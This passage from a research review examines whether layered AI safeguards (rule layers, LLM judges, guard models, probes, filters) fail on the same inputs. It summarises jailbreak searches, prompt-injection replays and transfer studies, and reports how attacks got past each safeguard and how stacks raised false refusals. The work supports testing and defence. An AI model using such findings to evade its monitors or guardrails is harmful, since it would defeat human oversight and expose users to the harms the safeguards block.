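| GPT-5.5 + Opus | 27 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Haiku + Sonnet + Opus | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| all four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| rules + Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| rules + GPT-5.5 | 10 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| rules + Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
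| rules + all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Any two judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, while the rules and one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together let more actions through than the rules with any single judge. Under lenient scoring, the four judges let only 5 actions through, fewer than the 7 to 10 that the rules with a Claude judge let through. The figure for all five layers is very uncertain (95% interval 2.1 to 3.8) because it comes from just two actions.

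The failure correlations (φ) show the same split. Under strict scoring, the median was 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between the rules and a judge. The correlations between judges are similar to those in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, where all the safeguards depended on one model and faced an adaptive attacker.

Pairing judges from different vendors helped little. Pairs of Claude judges were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers under strict scoring, and pairs with GPT-5.5 were worth 1.34 to 1.44. This small advantage may come from the way GPT-5.5's verdicts were gathered, in large batches with no record of the exact model version. A DeepSeek judge was tested on two of the three sets with full records. Pairing it with each of the other judges was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, while pairing it with the rules was worth 1.83.

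### Better alone, but no better in the stack

The project had written an extra pack of rules for cloud services and software deployment. Adding the pack cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under strict scoring.

To measure how much coverage the pack adds, Yang added it to each of the four possible stacks of three judges and counted the dangerous actions it stopped that the judges had missed. The table gives totals over the four stacks, so the same action can count more than once.

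| Layer added to three judges | Its own miss rate (strict) | Further actions stopped (strict) | Further actions stopped (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rules | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| rules with the cloud pack | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| a fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 | 21 |
| blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

The pack made no difference. On the cloud actions, it helped the rules catch 15 more dangerous cases, but all four judges had already caught all 15. In the set of 630, it caught two more, but every stack of three judges had already caught both.

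*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), an earlier report on the same rules, suggests why. Some dangerous actions contain telltale text, such as a command that deletes every file on a computer, and a rule can search for it. Others look like ordinary work. The same program can send usage statistics to a company's own server or the company's passwords to an attacker, and a rule that blocks the program would block both. The pack raised the rules' accuracy from 40% to 70% on cloud identity and secrets, but left it unchanged on databases, software packages and monitoring. It apparently helped in cases where the danger was plain from the text, which the judges could also recognize.

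The pack also lowered the stack's n. On the cloud actions, the rules and one judge were worth 1.75 to 2.05 layers without the pack and 1.56 to 1.88 with it. The same number of actions got past both layers as before, and n fell only because the rules' own miss rate, and therefore g, had fallen. A developer who used n as a measure of safety would wrongly conclude that the pack had done harm.

A layer's own miss rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will add. The rules and the average judge had nearly the same miss rate, but under strict scoring the rules stopped about four times as many additional actions. The blocklist was by far the worst layer alone, but it still added more than the cloud pack.

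The pack used the same mechanism as the rules it extended, but a new mechanism can also add nothing. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a scanner for malicious "skills" (add-ons for AI agents). The scanner combined pattern matching with a rule that flagged encoded data appearing together with an untrusted network address. The designers expected this rule to catch attacks too spread out for any single pattern to detect. In a test on 270 malicious skills, the rule fired 44 times, always on skills that pattern matching had already flagged, so the scanner caught 250 with or without it. None of the 270 was the kind of attack the rule was meant for, so it might still be useful on others.

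An extra layer may help more if it uses different evidence. In *Owner-Harm* (2026), a gate that reads an agent's prompts and commands caught 43.3% of attempts to hijack the agent. Adding a verifier that reads files and sequences of actions raised this to 93.3%. If an attacker hides an instruction in a calendar entry, the agent's next action may look reasonable and pass the gate, but the verifier can find the instruction in the entry. Both layers fired in 25% of cases. If that means 25% of the hijacking attempts, the verifier alone caught 75%, and independent failures would have let about 14% through. Only 6.7% got through, so this may be a real example of the negative correlation between failures that Littlewood and colleagues were reluctant to assume.

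### How far the result for rules and judges extends

Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. Yang planned to accept independence if the odds of a judge missing an action at most doubled or halved when the rules had missed it. No pair met this criterion after a correction for testing four pairs. For the rules and GPT-5.5 under lenient scoring, the data were consistent with odds anywhere from about a third as high to ten times as high. A second criterion, a correlation (φ) below 0.30, was too easy to meet. All four pairs met it, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose failures were clearly correlated.

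The rules were also weak on unfamiliar cases. They missed 46 of the 87 dangerous cloud actions (52.9%), compared with about 6% in each of the other two sets. At that rate, they let through about half of the dangerous actions the judge misses. The low rates in the other sets are somewhat misleading, because the developers had tuned the rules on one set and added rules after failures on the other. In the set of 630, the rules and a judge did significantly better than two judges in all 12 comparisons under strict scoring, but on the cloud actions they did better in only 1 of 12.

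Yang also tested the rules and judges on 558 risky pieces of shell code that another team had collected. The rules missed 431 and the judges missed 336 to 407. On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 is independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main test. Pairs of judges scored lower, at 0.11 to 0.19. Rules and judges seem to overlap less in what they miss than judges do with one another, but how much less depends on the cases.

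Case difficulty explains some of the overlap between judges, but the estimated share depends on the scoring and on which other layers Yang used to rate difficulty. Using only the other two judges gave 54% under lenient scoring and 62% under strict. Including the rules as well gave 32% and 48%, because an action that gets past the rules isn't necessarily hard for a judge. Yang found no evidence that disguised commands are a shared weakness. Two judges missed them together less often than other dangerous actions of similar difficulty, though this comparison rests on very few joint misses.

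The choice of scoring changed five conclusions. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the dangerous actions to a human, far more than any other layer. Counting those referrals as misses raised its miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8%, and it went from being the most accurate and least correlated judge to being typical on both measures. The apparent benefit of mixing vendors halved. A fourth judge had seemed to stop 21 more actions, but 8 of those were only referrals. In the set of 630, the rules and a judge won 6 of the 12 comparisons under lenient scoring, which counts referrals as stops, and all 12 under strict scoring, which counts them as misses. A bank whose staff review every referral promptly could use the lenient figures, but a service with no reviewers should use the strict ones.

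The judges' miss rates were also unstable. Yang had requested Opus 5, but the provider answered 50 of the 112 batches with Opus 4.8. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions under lenient scoring, whereas Sonnet 5 had missed 95. Sonnet 4.6 also raised false alarms on 76 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. The difference between pairing two judges and pairing the rules with a judge was more stable. Under strict scoring, two judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules and a judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18.

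### Shared errors outside safety

Research on language models in general also finds that different models make many of the same mistakes. Most of this research uses exam questions or comparisons of answers instead of harmful requests, so it is indirect evidence about safeguards.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. In a set of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

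This measure doesn't work for a safeguard that only says "harmful" or "harmless", because two such safeguards that miss the same attack always give the same wrong answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that does. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

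similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The full version also accounts for how confident each model is in each answer. They too found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate. A model used to check an agent built on a similar model is therefore likely to accept some of the agent's mistakes.

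Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how much a panel gains from more judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the panel took the majority answer. For k judges with an average failure correlation of φ, Kohli estimates the number of independent votes as:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between two judges' errors (φ) was 0.391, so the nine judges gave only as much information as 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

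Effective votes describe a panel that pools its opinions, while Yang's n counts layers in a stack where any one layer can stop the harm. Under lenient scoring, Haiku and Opus have a φ of 0.43 and count as 1.4 votes and 1.3 layers. If each missed only 0.1% of cases and φ stayed the same, they would still count as 1.4 votes but only 1.1 layers.

Kohli attributes 6.8% of the panel's shortfall relative to independent voting to difficult items, much less than Yang's estimates. The two studies divide up different quantities and measure difficulty differently. Kohli rated an item as difficult if 100 human annotators disagreed about it, but language models may not find the same items difficult.

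The best recent models also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60.

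Much smaller open models were a better complement. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models, where the maximum possible with such unequal error rates is about 0.5. Adding five small judges to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the small judges were right only about two thirds of the time. The mixed panel got 91.5% of the comparisons right, while GPT, Claude and Grok got 93.3% without the other judges. On the safety data, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

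### Does it help to choose another vendor?

Several studies compare models from the same family or vendor with models from different ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models on exam-style questions. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked labels for online shopping with 21 judge set-ups, some of which apparently differed only in their prompts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) trained probes on 15 open models to tell true claims from false ones, fitting the probes in two ways. The table gives the average correlation between errors.

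| Study | Task | Same family or vendor | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | mixed exam questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *SynthAVE* | checking product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | false claims, first kind of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | false claims, second kind of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Hossain and colleagues | choosing the better answer | 0.40 | 0.42 |

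Changing vendor usually lowers the correlation somewhat, but never to near zero. Studies of numerical estimates find even higher correlations, though these also reflect the size of each error and so aren't comparable with φ. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.59, and errors from models in the same family were not distinguishably more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

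A lower correlation may not mean fewer joint errors. With the first kind of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found that two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With the second kind, the rate was higher for different families (8.9%) than for the same family (8.4%), because some of the models from other families were less accurate. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether both models came from the same family.

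Replacing text verdicts with probes reduced joint errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text verdicts (0.28 compared with 0.25).

Even the correlation between every pair of safeguards doesn't determine how often a stack of three or more fails. Suppose three filters each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and every two of them have 50 misses in common, so φ is 0.44 for each pair. If all the pairs share the same 50, then 50 prompts get past all three filters. If each pair shares a separate 50, at least one filter stops every prompt.

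Three or more safeguards may all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An auditor with three or more safeguards should still count the cases that defeat all of them, rather than estimate the number from pairs.

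### Ten guard models on the same prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) covers safeguards closer to those developers use. Young ran ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts, 935 of which called for a refusal. On 291 prompts, at least seven of the ten models were wrong. If the models had erred independently at their measured accuracies, this would have happened on about 140 prompts. Most of the 291 were role-play jailbreaks or requests presented as research.

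Young doesn't report correlations for pairs of models, so it's unclear which of them would work best together. The results also depended heavily on whether the prompts were new. The most accurate model, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the prompts from public datasets correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. A developer who chose two guard models because they rarely missed the same public prompts would have to retest them on new prompts.

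## What do separate attacks on each safeguard show about what they share?

Yang and Young tested safeguards on fixed sets of actions and prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, by Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed, instead used adaptive attacks against seven safeguards, first against each one alone and then against the whole stack.

The seven safeguards were:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks prompts containing text that a language model finds very improbable
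- a token-anomaly filter, which blocks prompts whose words or symbols look unusual
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which checks both the prompt and the answer
- a refusal-priming prompt, which adds text that makes the model readier to refuse
- a perturbation aggregator, which makes several slightly altered copies of the prompt, gets an answer to each, and returns a refusal or a compliant answer depending on which is in the majority
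- a probe on a middle layer of the model
- a probe on an early layer

The safeguards protected two open models: Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which is easy to jailbreak, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. The attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

The main attack was a genetic search that wrapped each request in framing sentences, kept the versions that worked best and recombined them. It tried about 720 prompts per request. A prompt scored well if it made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, but the search could return only a prompt that the safeguard let through. An automated grader then judged whether the answer was harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every attack three times from independent starting points, for 300 attempts per safeguard.

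With no safeguard, 74% of the attempts on Vicuna succeeded. The guard model cut this to 3%, and the perturbation aggregator cut it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no detectable difference, with rates between 72% and 75%.

### Three questions about a pair of safeguards

Someone who asks whether two safeguards share a weakness could mean any of three things:

- Can an attacker obtain the same requests when attacking each safeguard alone, perhaps with different prompts?
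- Do both safeguards fail on the same prompt?
- What can an attacker obtain when both safeguards are in place?

The next table gives invented results for safeguards A and B on four harmful requests.

| Request | Attack on A alone | Attack on B alone | Does either winning prompt beat both? | Attack on A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds | succeeds | yes | succeeds |
| 2 | succeeds | succeeds | no | succeeds |
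| 3 | succeeds | succeeds | no | fails |
| 4 | succeeds | fails | no | fails |

When attacked separately, A and B both failed on the same three requests. The separate attacks found a prompt that beat both safeguards for only one of the three. The attack on the pair succeeded on two. For request 2, the attacker needed a new prompt that combined a trick against A with a trick against B. For request 3, the attacker found no such prompt.

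None of the three answers determines either of the others. The separate attacks give the same results for requests 1, 2 and 3. Trying the winning prompts on both safeguards gives the same result for requests 2, 3 and 4. The attack on the pair doesn't distinguish request 1 from request 2, or request 3 from request 4.

The formula for joint failure assumes that both safeguards receive the same prompt. If φ comes from separate attacks, the formula gives the share of requests for which both attacks succeeded, not the share of prompts that would get through both safeguards in a stack.

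### Two attacks on no safeguard at all

Alotaibi and Ahmed first calculated φ for each pair of safeguards from the separate attacks on Vicuna. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These values may overstate the shared weakness, because the same requests may be easy to attack whichever safeguard is in place.

The control was a comparison of the three runs of the attack on Vicuna with no safeguard. The values of φ between pairs of these runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. Because no safeguard was present, this agreement can only come from the attack, the model, the requests and the grader.

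No pair of safeguards was measurably above this level. The two probes had the highest value, 0.646, which is 0.026 above the control. That gap is smaller than the 0.094 difference among the control's three values, and the 95% interval for a pair was typically 0.34 wide.

These correlations are all far above zero, so the safeguards aren't independent. But the experiment gives no reason to think the correlations come from anything the safeguards share, even for two probes that read the same network.

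Two runs of the same attack disagree mainly because the search is partly random. When the grader scored the same answers twice, the two sets of verdicts correlated at φ = 0.93, so grading explains only a small part of the disagreement. Vicuna also gave a different answer to about 6% of prompts on a second try, even though its settings were meant to rule out randomness.

Much of the correlation comes from the difficulty of the requests. Holding constant each request's success rate without safeguards, a measure of how easy the request is, lowered the average φ of the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. A statistical model in which the safeguards share only difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. On Llama-2, holding the success rate constant lowered φ by only 34%, so the share due to difficulty depends on the target as well as on the method used to estimate it.

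The likelihood filter added almost nothing to the guard model, because practically every request that got past the guard model also got past the filter. Their φ was only 0.11, but that is the maximum possible with failure rates of 3% and 72%. The low φ of pairs with the guard model, 0.01 to 0.11, therefore doesn't show that it complements the other safeguards well.

### When two safeguards do nothing

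To see whether safeguards fail on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the unprotected model. They ran all 800 prompts on Vicuna with each safeguard and with none.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, of 800 | Attack success | φ with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 73.5% | – |
| likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
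| early probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| token-anomaly filter | 7 | 72.8% | 0.98 |
| middle probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.94 |
| refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 71.3% | 0.65 |
| perturbation aggregator | 0 | 57.0% | 0.44 |
| guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.07 |

The refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator never block a prompt themselves, but they change the answer that the model gives.

The φ between the likelihood filter and the early probe was exactly 1. An auditor who saw only that number might list them as one mitigation under two names, although one checks the wording and the other checks the model's activations. They failed together because neither had any effect, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison.

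In a different attack, the attacker added the same string of gibberish to every request. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts, and the early probe blocked none.

The number of prompts a safeguard blocks can also be misleading. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet its results still correlated with those of the unprotected model at φ = 0.97, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but its φ was 0.52, because many of those prompts would have succeeded without the filter.

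Making a prompt for a particular safeguard gave the attacker little advantage. With the guard model excluded, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they were made for and 69.5% of the time against the others. This small difference is weak evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses, because most of them barely affected the model and so gave the attacker little to adapt to.

### Predicting the stack from its parts

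A developer who has attacked each safeguard separately might estimate the stack's attack success rate by counting the requests that got past all of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this composed estimate with direct attacks on the assembled stack. These are the results for Vicuna.

| Stack | Composed estimate | Direct attack | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| all seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
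| six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| likelihood filter + token-anomaly filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| middle probe + early probe | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| middle probe + refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| token-anomaly filter + aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

With all seven safeguards, too few attacks succeeded for a useful comparison. In the other five stacks, the composed estimate was 7 to 10 percentage points too low, and each difference was statistically significant. On Llama-2, the six safeguards without the guard model let through 6.3% of requests, compared with an estimate of 1.3%.

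None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-member stack improved on its best member by 7 points, compared with a composed estimate of 17.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to safeguards interacting once they are assembled. That may be part of it, but most of each gap could have a simpler cause, randomness in the search. In their control, each attack on unprotected Vicuna succeeded on 74% of requests. With a φ of 0.62 between runs, two such attacks would both succeed on only about 67%. Combining two separate attacks therefore lowers the estimate by about 7 points even without a safeguard, and the gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points.

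If that is right, testers could get a better estimate by attacking each safeguard several times and counting a request as successful if any attempt works. Whatever the cause, a developer who relies on single attempts would overstate how safe the stack is.

### False refusals don't add up either

Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave Vicuna 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. Without safeguards, it refused 8 of them. The refusal-priming prompt raised this to 39, and the guard model and the middle probe each raised it to 26. The two text filters added no refusals.

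When each of the seven safeguards was tested alone, 60 of the 100 requests were refused in at least one test. If the refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 81, so the safeguards tended to refuse the same requests. But the full stack refused 83, including all 60 of those and 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, 90% were refused with at least one safeguard tested alone, and the stack refused 398.

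Randomness in the attack can't explain this, because the test involved no search and gave the same result in all three replicates. The safeguards seem to interact here. The priming prompt changes the context in which the model reads a request, the aggregator replaces the request with altered copies, and both changes affect the activations the probes read.

Adding up refusal rates, or assuming that refusals overlap, can therefore give a poor estimate when safeguards change each other's inputs. Five of the seven safeguards in this stack had no detectable effect on the genetic search, but some of those five still made the model much less useful.

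Luo and Han (2026), however, found in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that well-chosen stacks of defences gave substantial protection with little loss of quality. They tested combinations drawn from 15 defences against a range of attacks, after discarding any combination that made the model's ordinary answers much worse.

Some overheads also add up as expected. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran an agent with four defences against false information planted in its memory. Two of them call a language model, and they increased the amount of text processed by 1.5% and 3.0%. With all four defences, the increase was 4.5%. A developer could have predicted that increase by adding the separate figures, but would have needed to test the four defences together to measure false refusals.

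### A different attacker, a different ranking

The guard model looked by far the best safeguard against the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt. This attack tried about 24 prompts per request, one thirtieth as many as the genetic search. The table gives the success rates of both attacks on Vicuna.

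| Safeguard | Genetic search | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 74% | 22% |
| likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% |
| early probe | 75% | 21% |
| middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| guard model | 3% | 19% |

The second attack did worse than the first against everything except the guard model. The genetic search in the first attack wraps a request in sentences that the guard model flags as a jailbreak, while the language model in the second rewrites the request itself to look harmless.

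The guard model's effect on the rewriting attack was too small to detect, since 81% of attempts failed with it and 78% failed with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite the 81% as evidence that the guard model isn't useless. The refusal-priming prompt, which had done nothing against the genetic search, was the most effective safeguard against rewriting.

A real attacker could use both methods, and would then obtain every request on which either attack succeeded. That comes to 76% of requests with no safeguard, 76% with the refusal-priming prompt and 21% with the guard model. The guard model is still well worth having against such an attacker, though testing it with the genetic search alone would make it look seven times as good.

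The comparison with the control came out the same way for both attacks. With the rewriting attack, φ averaged 0.30 in the runs without safeguards, and the pair of safeguards with the highest φ was only 0.03 above that. This makes it less likely that the finding is a quirk of the genetic search.

The perturbation aggregator's effect also depends on the target model. On identical prompts from the search against the unprotected models, it lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 76% to 54%, but on Llama-2 the rate was 15% without it and 17% with it. The aggregator relies on small changes to break a jailbreak, so that most of the altered copies get a refusal. If the changes instead disrupt the model's tendency to refuse, most copies get a harmful answer and the aggregator returns one of those.

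Separate attacks made the aggregator look much more harmful than it was on Llama-2. The attack through the aggregator succeeded on 50% of requests, compared with 15% for the attack on the unprotected model. Most of this gap arose because the search through the aggregator had found stronger prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tried those prompts on the unprotected model, 42% of them worked there too.

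Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength and its diversity from others both depend on the combination of stack, attacker and target. The likelihood filter and the early probe are interchangeable against one attacker and completely different against another, so calling them "the same" or "different" without naming the attacker leaves out what a developer most needs to know. An auditor who reports that two safeguards are distinct should name the attacks and the model used in the test.

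### How far the results extend

Both targets are old models with about 7 billion parameters, and Vicuna is unusually weak at refusing harmful requests. Luo and Han sent 100 undisguised harmful requests to several models, up to 80 times each. Vicuna complied at least once with 98% of the requests, compared with 11% for GPT-4o and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4, neither of which is recent. A current model with good safety training might refuse many of the prompts that got past the weaker safeguards here, which would change both the success rates and the correlations.

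But this kind of study is harder on a stronger target. On Llama-2 without any safeguard, the genetic search succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, and the three control values of φ were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. They vary too much for the control to be of much use in judging a pair. The first two runs gave only the value 0.50, and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. The third run added the two lower values and undermined that confirmation. The method works best on safeguards that often fail, although developers may most want to know about the ones that rarely do.

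Grading was another source of error. The grader changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated judgements, and two graders often disagreed. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the grader's verdict, and found more of them harmful than the graders had. Using these labels lowered the control slightly, to 0.59, and no pair without the guard model then exceeded it. These errors are too small to explain the guard model's drop from 74% to 3%, but they matter when comparing the weaker safeguards.

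The figures have also changed between versions of the study. Yang cites the first version, from August 2026, which had a different title and two more authors. That version reported a φ of 0.30 to 0.75 for the 15 pairs, from a single run of the attack and without the control. The researchers had also set the filters' thresholds on the same harmless requests they used to measure false refusals. When they set the thresholds on other data, attack success against the token-anomaly filter rose from 35% to 64%.

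The composed estimates even err in opposite directions in the two versions. For the six safeguards without the guard model, the first version estimated that 19% of requests would get through, but its direct attack got none through because the search failed to find a prompt that all six would admit. In the current version, the direct attack got more through than estimated, which shows how easily a weak attack can make a stack look safe.

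Yang took the 0.30 limit for independence from the lowest φ in the first version. In the current version, the lowest φ among those 15 pairs is 0.49. Neither figure is a good benchmark for Yang's results, because Yang gave every layer the same actions, whereas these correlations come from separate attacks with different prompts. The similar φ values in the two studies are therefore not evidence that LLM judges share weaknesses to the same degree as these safeguards.

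## Does an attack that beats one defence beat the others?

An attack transfers if it succeeds against a target it wasn't made for. Suppose someone finds a prompt that gets past guard model A, and the same prompt also gets past guard model B. The attacker wasn't trying to beat B, so the two models probably share a weakness. This inference fails if B lets most harmful prompts through anyway, as most of the safeguards protecting Vicuna did in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*.

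If an attack doesn't transfer, that is weak evidence that the second target is strong, because the attack wasn't tuned to beat it. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed prompt injections that people had tuned against other models, and only 7.0% worked. The test system's prompts contained two warnings against following injected instructions, and removing both raised the figure to 25.4%. Either warning alone kept it near 7%, so the second warning added almost nothing against these attacks. Attacks adapted to this system might have succeeded much more often.

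### Nine image defences, two sources of robustness

Researchers studying image classifiers ran into the problem of shared weaknesses years earlier. An adversarial example is a picture with changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find these changes with the gradient, which shows how slightly changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error.

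Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences newly accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found those examples in other ways, defeating six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

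| Defence | What it does | Problem with the gradient | Correct labels under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each colour value into a row of zeros and ones | missing or wrong | 0% |
| Input transformations | crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | missing or wrong, sometimes also random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | compares a picture with its neighbours to detect attacks | missing or wrong | 5% |
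| Stochastic activation pruning | randomly switches off parts of the network | random | 0% |
| Randomisation | randomly resizes and pads the picture | random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | replaces the picture with a more probable one close to it | too small or too large to use | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the picture with one that a generator could have produced | too small or too large to use | 55% |

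The percentages aren't comparable with one another, because the tests used different datasets and allowed different amounts of change to the picture.

The seven defences are named after what each does to a picture or a network. Those operations differ, so the names obscured the fact that attacks on all seven had failed for the same reason. Their developers had mostly tested them with attacks that follow the gradient, so any design that spoiled the gradient looked robust. The seven good results were therefore partly due to the same flaw in testing.

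The other two defences both used adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. Under attack, one still labelled 47% of examples correctly and the other 15%. The nine defences therefore had two sources of apparent robustness. An auditor who grouped them by the technique needed to beat them would count more than two groups, because each of the three gradient problems required a different technique.

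Combining defences from the two groups didn't help. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training gave 30% correct labels, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding's developers had reported 80% for the combination.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that attackers do better without access to the network than with it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers came to treat the list as a sufficient test, though it doesn't cover every case. An auditor who finds none of the known signs of a shared weakness therefore can't rule one out.

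Picking distinct defences by studying their designs is also hard. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, selected thirteen defences to attack, taking only one of any two that used the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same situations. They beat all thirteen, and no single strategy would have been enough. But they discovered afterwards that some of the defences could fail in similar ways.

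They also found that developers often tested a new defence with an attack that had beaten an older one, without adapting the attack to the new design. When the old attack failed, the new defence looked robust, but a properly adapted attack then beat it.

### Jailbreaks that work on similar models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied how jailbreaks transfer between 20 open-weight language models from three families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They gave every model the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts and collected ten answers to each. They measured a prompt's strength against a model as the average harmfulness of the ten answers, so a strong jailbreak is one that works nearly every time.

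To measure how similarly two models represent text, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then calculated how much the two lists overlapped. Because the prompts were harmless, the measure doesn't depend directly on how the models refuse.

A jailbreak was more likely to work on a second model the stronger it was on the first and the more similarly the two models represented text. Among the 380 pairings, no highly similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar models showed strong transfer. An auditor therefore can't assume that two models have different weaknesses just because they represent text differently.

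Angell and colleagues found evidence that making two models more similar helps jailbreaks transfer from one to the other. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, which raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator worked more often on the imitated model after this training. The training included none of the imitated model's answers to harmful requests, so the shared weakness seems to come from how models represent text in general and not only from their safety training.

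Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why some attacks transfer and others don't. They distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representation of the input. Their simplest case has two networks that give the same output for every input. The first outputs w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of numbers that represents input x and w is a list of weights. The second applies a rotation Q to every representation and adjusts the weights to compensate.

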